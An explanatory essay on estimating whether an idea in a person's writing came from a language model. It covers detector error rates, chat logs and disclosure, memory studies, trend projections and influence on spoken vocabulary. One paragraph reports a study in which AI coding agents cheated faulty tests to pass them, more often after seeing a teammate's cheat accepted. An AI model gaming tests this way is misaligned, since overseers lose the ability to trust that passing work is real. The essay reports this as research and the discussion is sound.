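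The ratio for outside knowledge also depends on what the models could read. They saw only the paper, while the human reviewers had read other work in the field. A current AI agent can search the literature before it writes. If such an agent drew on outside knowledge in 20 percent of its remarks, the ratio would be 0.7 instead of 0.1, and a remark about a missing citation would be very weak evidence of whether a human or a model thought of it.

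### Comparing claims on the same paper

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) split reviews of 800 machine learning papers into separate claims. For each claim, it looked for the closest claim in three model-written reviews that gave the same paper the same score. It measured closeness by embedding similarity, where 1 means identical.

The typical average similarity was about 0.73 for reviews by other models and 0.64 for human reviews. Human reviews that a model had polished also scored about 0.64, so rewording them had not made their content more like a model's. This is good evidence that some difference in ideas survives a faithful paraphrase, though the difference is modest. Part of the 0.64 reflects that both reviews discuss the same paper, and part probably comes from points that a human reviewer and a model each noticed.

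Duarte and colleagues combined these similarities with measures of wording in a classifier that recognised 91 percent of model reviews. It wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of human reviews and fewer than 3.5 percent of polished ones. The classifier is therefore at least 26 times as likely to flag a model review as a polished human one, so a flag would raise a 10 percent prior probability of model authorship to at least 74 percent.

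The detector did much worse on reviews from models and prompts that were not in its training data, recognising only 65 percent of them. Its F1 over three classes (human, polished and model) fell from 84 to 68. Nobody knows the true origin of the reviews from the 2026 ICLR conference. The detector classified 5 percent of them as fully AI-generated, while another detector, EditLens, classified 24 percent that way, so at least one of the two must be badly wrong about how common such reviews are.

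### Why whole documents are easier

The best results come from IdeaLens, the detector that flagged 68 percent of the stories people had retold from AI outlines. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on paraphrased outlines of web documents at least 500 words long. Across 19 tests, it flagged an average of 91.1 percent of AI documents and 0.6 percent of human ones. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 150, so a flag would raise a 10 percent prior probability that a document is AI-generated to 94 percent.

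This is compatible with the ratio of 1.8 for repeatedly paraphrased research ideas because IdeaLens uses much more evidence. A typical outline contains about 14 items. If each item favoured model origin by a factor of only 1.5, and the items were independent, their combined ratio would be about 290. A research idea that models have condensed four times is closer to a single item, as is one argument in a bus column.

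IdeaLens relies on what the items contain. It separated human from AI documents just as well when the researchers shuffled the items, but did little better than chance when it saw only each item's function, such as "evidence" or "recommendation". Human outlines tended to include details that mattered to the writer's point, such as a camera hatch that can't be opened when the camera is on a tripod. AI outlines had more details that would suit any similar product, such as a speaker's "premium audio fidelity". This agrees with the finding that models make more remarks that could apply across a field.

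People also add such details when they retell a model's idea. IdeaLens accepts full text as well as outlines, but it flagged only 6 percent of the retold stories when given their full text. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that the storytellers' additions made the stories look human.

The error rates of IdeaLens also vary with the material. Among research proposals, it flagged 93 of 97 based on a model's ideas and 5 of 48 that a model had written up from experts' ideas. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 9, which raises a 10 percent prior probability that the ideas came from a model to only 51 percent. IdeaLens flagged between 51 and 79 percent of stories by four models released after its training data was collected, compared with 97 percent for older models. For documents near its threshold, five separate outlines of the same text all led to the same verdict only about half the time.

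The researchers also ran IdeaLens on Stanley Druckenmiller's column in the *Wall Street Journal*. It scored the column's ideas as 98.3 percent AI, above its threshold of 86.3 percent. That score is not the probability that Druckenmiller got his argument from a model. He had said that he used AI, so the natural alternative is a human argument in AI prose, and IdeaLens wrongly flags 5.3 percent of such documents on average. The flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 17, which would raise a 10 percent prior probability that the argument came from a model to 66 percent, and a 50 percent prior to nearly 95 percent.

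IdeaLens also has only two labels, "human" and "AI", for a column whose ideas may have come from both. Rajendhran and colleagues say its label is not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the column. They add that the editor who defended the argument as his own offered no direct evidence either, such as chat logs.

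## Exposure, dates and memory

Chat logs, drafts, dates and a writer's own memory mostly affect the prior odds that an idea came from the model. American courts look for similar evidence when a copyright claimant has to show that the defendant had access to the work.

### Records of exposure

The most useful record is a chat log that includes the reply. Suppose the columnist's log shows that she asked on Monday whether the city should make its buses free and the reply proposed the parking auction. The reader can see what the chatbot told her, so he no longer has to estimate the model rate for that session. If the reply didn't mention parking, the session wasn't her source, even if the chatbot proposes the auction to 30 percent of other people. If her question already contained the auction, she had the idea before the chatbot answered.

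A chatbot log covers one account. It leaves out conversations the user deleted, those she had with a second chatbot, and AI summaries she saw above search results. It also leaves out what a colleague asked a chatbot and then repeated to her, because that exchange is in the colleague's log. Outsiders can't check a private session unless its owner shares it.

An empty log is therefore only partial evidence that she didn't take the argument from a model. Suppose that the 40 percent of writers who met a chatbot's answer in the earlier example include 25 percent who asked for themselves and 15 percent who only heard it from others. If a quarter of each group built their piece on the answer, then one in 20 of the 75 percent who never asked still took an argument from a model. A complete and empty log thus lowers the prior from 10 percent to 5 percent.

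Published text is another indirect route. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. If the columnist read 20 of these articles at random, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one was flagged. She would probably not have known, because only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked disclosed AI use. The arguments in the flagged articles may still have been the journalists' own, because Pangram detects only wording.

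Drafts and version histories show when an argument entered the document. If the frequency argument is in Sunday's draft and she first opened a chatbot on Monday, the chatbot was not her source. If she pasted in a finished paragraph on Monday night, a minute after the chatbot replied, that is strong evidence that it was her source. But a draft records only what she wrote down, so an argument she typed on Monday night might have been in her head for a month.

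Disclosure statements are the weakest of these records. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70 percent of 5,114 journals had AI policies, nearly all of which required authors to disclose AI use. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. In early 2025, there were about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. If authors who take an idea from a model disclose it as rarely, 39 out of 40 of them say nothing, and silence has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.975. It would then lower a 10 percent prior probability that an idea came from a model to no lower than about 9.8 percent.

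A disclosure shows exposure, but most of the ones He and Bu found concerned writing and editing, which leaves open who had the idea. Their estimate of undisclosed use is also based on wording, and it holds for large groups of papers rather than single ones. Authors have reasons to hide their AI use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) points out that publishers' rules, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's requirement of full disclosure, do not account for authors' concerns about how others will see their AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors fear doubts about their originality. If so, those who took their main idea from a model have the strongest reason not to disclose it.

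### What dates can rule out

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data, and its release date is when the public could first use it. Together they limit the directions in which an idea can have travelled. Take a model with a cutoff in June 2025 and a release in February 2026:

| When a person published the idea | Person to model? | Model to person? |
|---|---|---|
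| Before June 2025 | Possible, through the training data | No |
| Between June 2025 and February 2026 | Only if the model later finds the text on the web | No, unless the person had early access |
| After February 2026 | Only if the model finds the text on the web | Possible |

The dates are less exact than they look in the table, because a developer may add newer material in later training or update a model without renaming it. Each "no" also applies to only one model, and an older model may well have given the same argument, since models agree with each other so often. Language models can be ruled out altogether only if the text is older than any model its author could have used. For newspaper columnists, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a reasonable dividing line, although OpenAI's GPT-3 had some outside users in 2020.

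An earlier version of an idea is most useful when the accused person wrote it. If the columnist proposed the parking auction on her blog in 2019, she did not get it from ChatGPT. A stranger's proposal from 2019 would not rule out ChatGPT as her source, but it would show that people can think of the auction without a model. She might also have read that proposal, so it raises the rate at which later writers would suggest the auction without a model's help.

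How much the stranger's post raises the estimated unaided rate depends on how the reader found it. With no match in 1,700 old essays, a 10 percent prior for model origin rose to at least 95 percent. One match among those essays raises the upper bound on the unaided rate from 0.175 to 0.28 percent, and the minimum probability of model origin falls to 92 percent. But if a friend of the columnist searched the web until something turned up, the post is one example from an unknown number of documents. It then proves that people can reach the idea unaided, but is very weak evidence of how often they do. A post with many readers matters more, as the podcast guest's proposal did.

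Someone who proposed the auction in a 2024 column, after the release, may have worked it out alone, read the 2019 post or asked a chatbot. The reader can't tell from the column or its date whether the idea was circulating among people independently of models or whether a model started it.

A search for earlier human statements should use the same description of the idea as the search of the chatbot's replies. Other people will have worded the idea differently, so he should try "permit tender" and "parking revenue for fares" as well as "kerbside auction". Council minutes and transport journals are as relevant as newspapers. He should confirm each date with an archived copy, because a website's owner can add a paragraph to an old page without changing the date at the top.

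The reader should then report the sources searched, the search terms and period, the number of documents read, and any near misses. Failing to find an earlier version is much stronger evidence that none exists after reading 1,700 essays than after an hour of searching.

### What writers remember

The columnist could simply tell the reader where she got the argument. Even if she is honest, she may be wrong.

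In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Each person had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, had been their own or had come with AI support.

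Participants who had used no AI for an item correctly remembered the source of the idea 92.4 percent of the time. They were right 79.3 percent of the time when both the idea and the sentence had come with AI support, and 64.0 percent when the idea was their own and the sentence was the AI's. When they had taken the idea from the chatbot and written the sentence themselves, they were right only 37.7 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and they claimed about 62 percent of those ideas as their own. A columnist who puts a chatbot's argument in her own words is in this last position.

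In that condition, participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The percentages give approximate likelihood ratios for a sincere statement about an idea:

| Who wrote the sentence | Statement about the idea | Rate if the idea came with AI | Rate if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of model origin, from a 10% prior |
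|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | "My own" | 62.3% | 92.4% | 0.67 | 7% |
| The person | "With AI" | 37.7% | 7.6% | 5.0 | 36% |
| The chatbot | "My own" | 20.7% | 64.0% | 0.32 | 3% |
| The chatbot | "With AI" | 79.3% | 36.0% | 2.2 | 20% |

Psychologists call it cryptomnesia when someone mistakes a remembered idea for a new one. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran the classic experiment in 1989, which Adam Grant describes in a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted by Southern Methodist University. Groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals until each person had given four examples of each. When they later tried to write down their own examples, 75 percent included at least one that somebody else had given. When asked for new examples, 71 percent repeated something another member had said, while only 8 percent repeated something of their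 own.

These figures count people who made at least one mistake. Each person wrote down 16 examples, so an error rate of about 8 percent per example would be enough for 75 percent of them to make at least one. Some of the errors may also have been guesses, because Brown and Murphy made participants recall as many examples as they had originally given, whether or not they could remember them (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016, *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*).

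Hollins and colleagues let people recall as few examples as they liked, and counted mistakes in both directions. In one experiment, 19 people who had named examples in pairs later listed their own and their partner's separately. Of the partner's examples that they recalled, they claimed 9.4 percent as their own after a day and 22.1 percent after a week. They credited the partner with 6.3 percent of their own examples after a day and 17.2 percent after a week. At these rates, the likelihood ratio for borrowing is 0.10 after a day and 0.27 after a week if someone denies it, and 14 and 4.5 if they admit it. The sample is tiny, but both answers were weaker evidence after a week, so it is better to question the columnist soon.

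People are more likely to claim an idea as their own after working on it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four suggest new uses for objects such as a brick, then write down three improvements to some of the group's suggestions. A week later, participants wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 suggestions that they had left alone and about 1.4 that they had improved. Only imagining a suggestion had no clear effect. Perfect and Stark also cite earlier experiments in which improving ideas twice led to as many as 13 times the usual number of false claims, and a financial incentive to avoid the mistake did not remove the effect. The columnist improves a chatbot's argument when she adds her city's timetable and a hospital cleaner. The effect of improving ideas may also explain why participants in the chatbot study did worst with AI ideas that they had developed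 in their own sentences.

People can also unknowingly plagiarise a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

A denial may be stronger evidence when the idea is unusual. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (Tenpenny, 1998) compared real members of categories with invented ones. People unknowingly repeated the real ones but not the invented ones, which suggests that cryptomnesia may be rare when someone is trying to produce something truly original. The columnist's denial might therefore carry more weight for the parking auction than for bus frequency. However, all of these tasks are very different from writing a column. Researchers quoted by the British Psychological Society note that people rarely take turns producing ideas knowing that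 a memory test will follow, and that they may not care much who first named an animal.

After a week, a sincere denial about an argument in the writer's own words should therefore multiply the odds of model origin by roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and a sincere admission should multiply them by about 5. The figure of 5 is probably too low for a columnist who remembers a particular conversation with ChatGPT, because participants in the chatbot study knew that AI had supplied many of their ideas and could guess accordingly. If the argument reached her through a colleague, her denial that she used a chatbot is true but barely changes the odds. A denial also barely changes the odds if everyone who knowingly used a model would lie about it.

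Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure can't depend on memory alone and recommend keeping prompts and drafts together. They add that even good records will be incomplete, because a model can influence how someone thinks without leaving a trace in the text.

### How far exposure lowers the threshold

If the reader learns only that the columnist was among the 40 percent of writers who saw a chatbot's answer on bus fares, the probability that her argument came from a model rises from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose he also learns that her notes contained no argument on Monday afternoon, that she asked a chatbot about fares that evening, and that she started writing an hour later. Suppose too that 60 percent of writers with records like these took their argument from the reply. He hasn't seen the reply, so he still has to rely on a model rate of 0.3.

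| What the reader knows about exposure | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% | Highest unaided rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 171 | 1 writer in 570 |
| She met a chatbot's answer on fares | 25% | 57 | 1 in 190 |
| She asked just before writing, with no argument in her notes | 60% | 12.7 | 1 in 42 |

Raising the prior from 10 to 60 percent lowers the required likelihood ratio by a factor of 13.5. The broad proposal to pay for free buses out of parking charges has a ratio of 15, which gives a probability of 63 percent with the lower prior and 96 percent with the higher one. A sincere denial by the columnist that the idea came from a chatbot, with a ratio of 0.67, would reduce the 96 percent to 94 percent. The frequency argument still falls short because its ratio can't exceed 5, which limits the probability to 88 percent even with the higher prior.

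Exposure becomes less informative as it becomes more common. When every case of model origin involves exposure,

P(model origin | exposure) = P(model origin) / P(exposure)

If 40 percent of writers were exposed, dividing the 10 percent prior by 0.4 gives the 25 percent above. If 95 percent were exposed, the result is 10.5 percent, so proof of exposure barely raises the probability.

General exposure in the United States is already closer to the second case. *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) adds that 60 percent read AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77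 percent see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. If that last figure held for columnists, proof that one of them had seen such summaries would raise a 10 percent prior to 13 percent.

Proof that she asked a model about bus fares the evening before she wrote would still be much stronger evidence, because few columnists will have done that. Proof that no model's output on fares had reached her, even at second hand, would rule out a model as the source of her idea. If 95 percent of writers have been exposed to such output, only one in 20 could truthfully offer that proof.

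## Comparing people with and without exposure to a model

People who haven't seen a model's answer to a question show how often an idea arises without it. The old essays on free buses provided such a comparison, but they can't reflect anything that has happened since chatbots appeared. A reader with enough money could instead recruit writers now, give half of them the chatbot's reply on bus fares, and count how many in each half propose the parking auction. The half without the reply would show how often writers propose it unaided, including in response to this year's news.

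He should choose the halves at random. This spreads confounders, such as an interest in fares, about evenly between them, so any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the reply.

### Experiments with a control group

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* describes experiments in which Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch later reanalysed the ideas. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, nine ChatGPT users separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that 6 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100 percent of those from people working without it.

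A name is an arbitrary detail, so this match is strong evidence that the nine had a shared source. As with the old essays, finding no matches in a control group of 100 only puts an upper limit of about 3 percent on the unaided rate. The true rate is surely far lower for a name this odd, but the reader would need a larger control group to show that for an argument about buses.

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) counted how often people found a strategy unaided and tracked what happened after the machines were gone. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network whose links each added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Fifteen groups consisted only of people, in five generations of eight. In fifteen others,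 three of the eight players in the first generation were programs (not language models) that had trained themselves on 1,000 networks. Each player in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine.

Of the 600 people in the human-only groups, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that player. In nine of the fifteen mixed groups, people used it in every later generation, including the last, whose members had never seen a machine play. The other six groups stopped using it at some point.

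The unaided rate in this experiment is 5 in 600, or 0.8 percent, because it counts people who learned the strategy from others. This rate depends heavily on luck. The discoverer was in the fourth generation, so only one generation was left to copy the strategy. A discoverer in the first generation could have passed it on to as many as 32 others in the same group, which would have raised the rate to 5.5 percent.

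In each later generation of the mixed groups, between 30 and 50 percent of players described the strategy in writing. In the last generation of the human-only groups, only one group had found the strategy, and four of its eight players described it, which is about 3 percent of all 120 players. If an observer meets a last-generation player who describes the strategy, and doesn't know which kind of group the player came from, the likelihood ratio is between 9 and 15 in favor of a mixed group. Even prior odds then become a probability of 90 to 94 percent that the group once included machines, which a record of the player's own contacts would not show.

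The ratio is high because people dislike losses. They took paths with three losses less often than random play would, so they were very unlikely to think of the strategy themselves, though it was easy to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues add that most AI systems don't yet offer people strategies this foreign to human culture. A chatbot's usual arguments about buses are far more familiar.

A control group whose members see each other's ideas can converge without exposure to a model. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of five objects, including a tyre and a shoe, and collected 3,414 ideas. In the control condition, each volunteer first saw six human ideas, mostly from earlier volunteers in the same condition. In the other conditions, some or many of the examples came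 from ChatGPT. The control group's ideas grew more alike over successive volunteers. High exposure to ChatGPT's ideas made volunteers' ideas more varied, but no more creative.

The opposite happened with the toys, probably because the volunteers saw ChatGPT's ideas mixed with human ones, whereas the toy inventors worked with the chatbot directly. So exposed writers won't necessarily resemble each other more than unexposed ones do.

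The volunteers' control group was also not fully isolated from AI ideas, because each person did up to five tasks under different conditions. Someone could reach the control task for a tyre after seeing ChatGPT's ideas for a shoe. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured uptake by comparing each suggestion with the AI examples its author had seen. This measure leaves out how closely people who had seen no AI examples came to the same ideas, which is the most important figure for attribution.

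The two groups should differ only in whether they saw the idea. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. But 33 percent of the agents in teams had already cheated in the first round, before they could see a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence, given only to the teams, stating that their work would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents did when they received an empty record without it.

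Anyone who had simply compared teams with lone agents would have wrongly attributed part of the sentence's effect to the teammates. In the bus experiment, the control group should likewise read something about fares, such as an old newspaper article that doesn't mention the auction. Otherwise, anyone interpreting the results will credit the chatbot with ideas that people would have after reading *any* text about fares.

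### Projecting an earlier trend

Nobody can randomly assign a whole country to live without chatbots. Researchers therefore often estimate what would have happened without them by extending the trend from before ChatGPT's release. Take a proposal to refund passengers whenever their bus is late. Suppose it appeared in 9 of every 1,000 essays on buses in 2021 and in 10 in 2022. If it had kept growing by 1 a year, it would have reached

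10 + 2 × (10 − 9) = 12 per 1,000 in 2024.

If it actually appeared in 30, the gap is 18 per 1,000 and the ratio is 2.5.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used 15.1 million abstracts to compare the observed and projected frequencies of 26,657 words. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. For a common word such as "potential", the difference in percentage points is more useful than the ratio. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so if models were the only cause, they must have processed at least 5.2 percent of that year's abstracts.

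Counting several words together raises this minimum. The share of abstracts containing at least one of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", was 13.4 points above the projection. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6 points, and Kobak and colleagues took the average, 13.5 percent. The true share of abstracts edited with a model is probably higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

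A projection from two years magnifies chance variation. If the first two counts for the refund proposal had happened to be 7 and 12 instead of 9 and 10, the projection for 2024 would be 22, and the gap would shrink by more than half. Kobak and colleagues had more than a million abstracts a year, so chance hardly affects their projections for common words. A reader with 1,000 essays a year would do better to average several earlier years, even though that ignores any trend.

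He can also test the method on years when the effect should be zero. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies similar projections to 2020, 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The largest false gap for a single word was typically about 1 percentage point. Among words at least 1.5 times as common as projected, the largest was half a point or less. Gaps of that size after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence of a model's influence.

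### News and other rival causes

A word can suddenly become more common for reasons unrelated to language models. In the biomedical abstracts, "zika" reached 40 times its projected frequency in 2017, after the epidemic, and some pandemic-related words exceeded theirs a thousandfold. Kobak and colleagues sorted the excess words by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". Almost all the excess words during the pandemic were content words, while almost all those in 2024 were style words, which an outbreak would not explain.

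*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) uses a different filter. It starts with words that became more common in abstracts between 2020 and 2024, sets aside those with an obvious explanation, and keeps the ones that ChatGPT overuses when it writes abstracts itself. "Mash" became ten times as common but did not pass, because ChatGPT doesn't overuse it. (MASH is also the new name of a liver disease.)

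Sorting content from style does not help with ideas, because every idea is content. Fare refunds might have spread because a neighbouring city introduced them, or because a strike made every bus late for a month. The second filter still works, but it can't distinguish a model's influence from an event that happens to promote an idea the model often suggests.

A better control is a set of ideas that the same news would promote but that models seldom suggest. Suppose several other remedies for late buses, all rare in chatbots' replies, became 50 percent more common than projected after the strike. The expected figure for refunds would then be 18 per 1,000 instead of 12, and the gap between the observed and expected figures would shrink from 18 per 1,000 to 12. Essays from cities without a strike would be another check.

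### Speech as a test of influence

When a word becomes more common in abstracts, scientists may have adopted it or pasted in a model's sentences. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* used unscripted podcasts to rule out pasting. Its 22.1 million words come from 17 podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Twenty words that models overuse became about 23 percent more common, on a weighted average. A control group of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" for "delve", rose by about 3 percent, which could be chance. But six of the 20 words became rarer, and the drop was significant for "crucial" and "realm".

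The synonyms help rule out a change of topic, because a podcast that began exploring new subjects should use both "explore" and "delve" more. They can't rule out a fashion for "delve" that began among people. The paper leaves open whether the change was natural or a result of exposure to AI.

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* uses a method called synthetic control. For each word studied, the researchers combined other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mixture whose frequency had tracked that word's before ChatGPT's release. They used the mixture's frequency after the release to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was 44 percent above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (uncertainty range 22 to 63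 percent). In sports podcasts, the share was slightly below the estimate.

The researchers then tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out on each of them. On average, use of the words most characteristic of ChatGPT showed no change at those dates. This is good evidence that people had not started the trend before ChatGPT came out.

It matters less whether a writer has absorbed or pasted text when researchers are tracing ideas. A columnist who copies a chatbot's argument from the screen and one who repeats it from memory both got it from a model. Researchers can therefore look for ideas in ordinary newspaper columns, but a rise in how often an idea appears doesn't prove that the columnists believe it.

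### Following the model's preferences and versions

Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, proposes four tests of whether models are changing human language, along with the results that would count against each. Some would work better for ideas than others:

| Test | Expected if models have an influence | Evidence against | Use for ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and uptake | The forms that a model favours most rise most | No such gradient where people are exposed | Good, with a list of competing ideas |
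| Version tracking | Use changes some time after a new version's preferences do | People change first, or exposed people don't change | Good, if someone kept the old version's replies |
| Concentration and convergence | Variety among people shrinks where the model's output is narrow | Favoured forms rise but variety doesn't shrink | Limited, since it doesn't identify the source of any one idea |
| Recognition and reversal | Forms that people recognise as typical of AI level off or decline | Recognition makes no difference | Poor, since a writer may keep a good argument whatever its reputation |

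The podcasts pass the first test. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most strongly, 28 became more common than projected. The average rise shrank as the researchers widened the group to the top 2, 5 and 10 percent of words. News events would be unlikely to produce the largest rises in the words ChatGPT favours most.

To repeat this with ideas, the reader could list 50 proposals about buses, estimate how strongly the model overproduces each by comparing its replies with old essays, and check whether the most overproduced proposals have since increased most in frequency. A single event might promote refunds, but it is unlikely to promote refunds, parking auctions and a dozen unrelated proposals in proportion to how strongly the model overproduces them.

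Version tracking has so far given an ambiguous result for "delve". OpenAI's later models use the word much less, and its frequency on podcasts began to fall in 2024. In a sample covering all kinds of podcast, it ended up 35 percent below the projection. But by then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing. Han points out that the models' use of the word and its reputation changed at about the same time, so it is unclear which caused the decline.

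Ideas may allow a cleaner test, because few people know which arguments a chatbot tends to produce and so have little reason to avoid them. Suppose a new version suggests fare refunds half as often as the old one. If the old version caused the 18 extra essays per 1,000, that number should fall towards 9, and the total from 30 towards 21. The fall will take time, because writers who learned the idea from the old version or from each other can keep using it. If a strike caused the extra essays, there is no reason to expect a decline after the version changes.

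Han also warns that people who use the same words don't necessarily think alike, and that claims about thought require separate measurements of judgement, memory or reasoning. The word counts above can't show that models' arguments spread in the same way as their vocabulary.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers a long record of moves, which are closer to ideas. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and professionals soon began to train with programs stronger than any person. These programs learn from games and self-play and are not language models.

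Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a strong program called KataGo estimated how much the move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. The long flat period makes it unusually easy to project the earlier trend forward. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance and new ones by about 1.1. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

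Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to fully explain why Go players improved. When Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. So had replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. The researchers also inserted 600,000 moves from games between programs into the record just before 2016, so that a player who copied one would no longer count as original, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

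This looks like a case where players depended on programs without getting the particular move from them. A player may have learned from a program how to judge a position and then found a move the program never showed. A search for copied moves would miss this influence. A comparison over time detects it but can't attribute any single move to it.

A match with a program's choice is weak evidence that a player copied the program. About 40 percent of all the moves in the study matched KataGo's choice. Beheim (2025), *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, uses a later edition of the same archive, in which about 71 percent of the games since the Second World War took place before 2016. Even if professionals had copied every move from 2016 on, more than a quarter of the matches would have to be independent.

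Beheim studied 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found a much smaller effect. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. The main families of openings stayed the same. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' result, because Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, while they looked for new sequences anywhere in the first 60. The change in the players' ideas looks larger when those ideas are described more narrowly.

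Later programs such as AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and still arrived at openings that people already preferred. The programs and people shared only the rules and the board. A language model never provides such a clean case of independent convergence, because it learns from what people have written.

The long record also contains large changes that no machine caused. In the 1930s young Japanese professionals introduced far more new openings than AlphaGo did. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of a popular sequence, and it soon disappeared from professional play. If a strong program had appeared that year, anyone simply comparing play before and after would have credited the program with the change.

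### From a group's excess to one essay

Suppose the reader has ruled out strikes and other rival causes, so that models account for the whole rise in fare refunds from 12 to 30 per 1,000 essays. The excess share is

(30 − 12) / 30 = 1 − 1 / 2.5 = 60 percent.

An essay proposing refunds does not necessarily have a 60 percent chance of owing the idea to a model. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland explained the reason in the late 1980s, writing about disease. An exposure can help cause a case that would have occurred anyway, and such a case is not part of the excess.

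The same happens when a writer who would have thought of refunds herself takes the idea from a chatbot first. Her essay has model origin, yet it adds nothing to the total. The excess share measures dependence, whereas the reader usually wants to know about transmission. The 30 essays could have come about in several ways:

| What happened to the 12 writers who would have proposed refunds anyway | Essays that took the idea from a model | Share with model origin | Share that depended on a model |
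|---|---|---|---|
| None took the idea from a model | 18 | 60% | 60% |
| A tenth of them did | 19.2 | 64% | 60% |
| All of them did | 30 | 100% | 60% |
| A model put five of them off the idea, and the other seven worked alone | 23 | 77% | 77% |

The second row applies Bayes' rule, assuming that 10 percent of writers take their argument from a model and are otherwise typical. At the unaided rate of 12 per 1,000, the remaining 900 essays would contain 10.8 refund proposals, which leaves 19.2 from the model. But people who care about late buses may be the most likely to ask a chatbot about them, in which case the true figure would be closer to the one in the third row.

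The last row occurs because the excess is a net figure, and models can make some things rarer. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) finds that "hence" and "thus" fell below their projected frequencies in papers on AI and on statistics. If a chatbot turns some writers away from refunds while giving the idea to others, the number of essays that owe the idea to the chatbot is larger than the net rise.

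So 60 percent is a minimum for dependence if the projection is right and models caused the whole rise. It is usually a minimum for transmission too. The exception is writers like the columnist, who worked out an objection herself because a chatbot's enthusiasm annoyed her.

The excess share also depends on what the comparison group saw. In the earlier speech experiment, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures, they used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. If 23 percent is the baseline, the excess share is 60 percent. But hearing one word made participants less likely to use the other. If that decrease was as large as the increase for the word they heard, the rate without exposure was about 40 percent and the excess share only about 30 percent.

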